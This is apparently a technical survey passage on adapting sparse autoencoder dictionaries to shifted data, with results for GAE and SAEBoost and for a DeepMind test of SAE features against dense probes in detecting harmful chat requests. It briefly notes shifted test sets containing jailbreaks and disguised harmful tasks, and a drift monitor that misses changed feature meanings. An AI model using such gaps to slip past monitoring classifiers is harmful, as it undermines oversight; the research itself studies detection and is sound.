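GAE had the best score on every shifted text. But the original dictionary scored lower on shifted text than on source text in only one of six cases, GPT-2 on hallucination prompts. Scores on different texts are not strictly comparable, because some predictions may depend on fewer features than others. Even so, these results are weak evidence that shift made the explanations less faithful. GAE also raised the scores on source text. Lim and colleagues attribute this to differences between the sample and the full training collection, so some of GAE's benefit probably has little to do with shift in the usual sense.

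They also measured how much the model's prediction loss changes when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. For the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, GAE reduced this change from 0.0473 to 0.0014 using 2,048 activation vectors. The result is somewhat sensitive to the number of vectors, since the change was 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192.

On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, adapting a public SAE with 131,072 features to the hallucination prompts raised comprehensiveness only from 0.789 to 0.794 and reduced the change in loss from 0.065 to 0.060. Fine-tuning the SAE did no better and took almost five and a half hours, compared with about 30 seconds for GAE.

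### Why alignment is not enough

Lim and colleagues also ran each step of GAE separately for the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts. Here r was 32, so the largest possible gap was 8.

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Refitting alone improved the explanation even though it left most of the gap open. Rotation closed the gap completely but made the explanation much worse, so an owner who tracked only the gap would have picked the worst of the four dictionaries.

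One reason is that the gap compares subspaces and ignores the directions inside them. Suppose "water" and "webbed feet" have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a plane that contains all the activations. Swapping the two directions leaves the plane unchanged, so the gap stays at zero, but a photograph of water would produce the reconstruction for webbed feet. GAE's rotation stays close to the old dictionary, which makes an outright swap unlikely. Unlike the refit, however, the rotation step does not check whether a feature's new direction suits the inputs that activate it.

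The rotation also discards information. With r = 32, it confines all 24,576 feature directions to 32 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Lim and colleagues chose r = 512 for the GPT-2 SAE, which may be why rotation alone worked there. All the GAE results they report for that SAE used rotation without a refit, and comprehensiveness on hallucination prompts rose from 1.134 to 1.303.

### Unchanged activations, changed meanings

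Because GAE keeps the old encoder, every feature responds to the same inputs with the same strength as before, so a drift monitor that compares feature values would give the same readings before and after the adaptation. GAE also cannot add a concept that the encoder never learned to detect.

A feature's meaning depends on when it is active and on its effect, which depends on its direction in the decoder. Lim and colleagues examined three features on a prompt whose next word was "American". They calculated how much each feature's direction, multiplied by its value, raised the outputs for 20 nationality words compared with ten other words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 after GAE, although the feature values were identical. Someone using the original dictionary to explain the prediction would have concluded that these features made a nationality word less likely.

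That example probably exaggerates the usual change, because Lim and colleagues picked the features by their effect after adaptation. In a fairer test, they picked features for nationalities, first names and professions using only source text and the original dictionary. The sign of a feature's effect stayed the same for 93–96% of feature and prompt pairs, and the average effect rose slightly, for nationalities from 1.31 to 1.39.

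The encoder can be unreliable too. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) presented the same 1,000 requests with irrelevant context, in a different format, or with small edits to words and punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they tested, changing the context or format produced stronger recurring changes in feature values than the small edits. The features they selected moved in the same direction on new variants 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features. A monitor could therefore report that the concepts in users' requests have changed when only the formatting has, and refitting the decoder would not fix this.

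### Retraining and adding features

Retraining an SAE on the new data lets it learn new features, but feature 4,012 in the new dictionary may not correspond to feature 4,012 in the old one, so features can't be matched by index. Fine-tuning starts from the old features but may still lose them.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the old SAE alone and add to it. Their method, SAEBoost, trains a small second SAE to predict what the first one gets wrong:

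error = φ(x) − reconstruction by the old SAE

SAEBoost adds the two SAEs' outputs to get the final reconstruction. The second SAE had 1,024 features, of which about five were active at a time. It resembles CONDA's residual concepts, except that it is fitted to the part of the activations the first SAE misses rather than to guessed labels.

The table shows explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, for SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B.

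| Text | Original SAE | SAEBoost | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 |

Fine-tuning fitted the new text best but reduced explained variance on general text from 0.719 to between 0.448 and 0.517. With SAEBoost, explained variance on general text stayed at 0.717 or above. A simpler method, which adds the same number of randomly initialised features to the old SAE and trains only those, did slightly better than SAEBoost on chemistry (0.726) and Russian (0.741). But it used more active features, and its performance on general text fell slightly more, so SAEBoost's training on the error is a modest improvement over just adding new features.

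SAEBoost is useful for diagnosis because the old features stay comparable over time while the new ones capture what the old dictionary missed. For example, one new chemistry feature responded to oxygen in chemical contexts. The most similar old features concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

The drawback is that training a second SAE takes a lot of data. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each kind of text, and found that training on fewer than 100 million could cut explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Someone who has a bird classifier and a few thousand new photographs could not train a second SAE this way. Lim and colleagues trained SAEBoost on 100 million tokens, so their comparison may understate how well it can perform.

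An owner could also check how often new inputs need features that earlier inputs did not. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, include this frequency in a guarantee for language models. They collect the features that are among the strongest for at least one input in a calibration set. Their upper limit on the model's average loss is the sum of the loss when only those features are used to rebuild the activations, the loss introduced by reconstruction, and a penalty for inputs whose strongest features include one outside the collection. The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the test sample, so a shift voids it. The frequency could still serve as a warning, though it would miss new inputs that activate only familiar features but for unfamiliar reasons.

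### SAE features against dense probes

Better reconstruction is useful only if the features then help with some task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features help to detect harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, when the requests change. They compared classifiers that used a few SAE features with a dense probe, a linear classifier on all the activations. (A dense probe is the same kind of classifier that supplies concept vectors.)

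The shifted data came from different collections of requests and included jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Smith and colleagues also made harmless tasks look harmful, for example by asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. They expected the SAE classifiers to perform better under the shift, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn a spurious correlation.

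Instead, the dense probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted data, while no single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features were nearly perfect on ordinary test data but clearly worse on the shifted data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. This improvement fits earlier work, cited in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), that found features for refusing a request in SAEs trained on chats but not in those trained on general text.

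In a more direct test of faithfulness, Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. This lowered the AUC by 0.0018 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on shifted data. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that mattered much more after the shift. The drop on ordinary data may be smaller partly because that test was so easy that even a worse probe could get nearly everything right.

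Dense probes also have an advantage without any shift, because they learn from labels. On synthetic data with known features, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.974 for dense probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE. Dense probes do not always transfer as well as they did in DeepMind's tests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether classifiers trained to recognise answerable questions in one dataset worked on four others. SAE features transferred well in some cases and badly in others, but dense probe results also varied widely.

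The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment does not test whether SAEs describe activations well, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a sparse classifier generalise better than a dense one. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people exclude the features they judge irrelevant. The objection is reasonable for the sparse classifiers, but it does not explain why reconstructions lost information about harmful intent.

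SAE features did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before training the final classifiers, so the dense probe's excellent result may be partly due to the SAE. Simpler methods might also have been enough, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found spurious correlations about as well with them.
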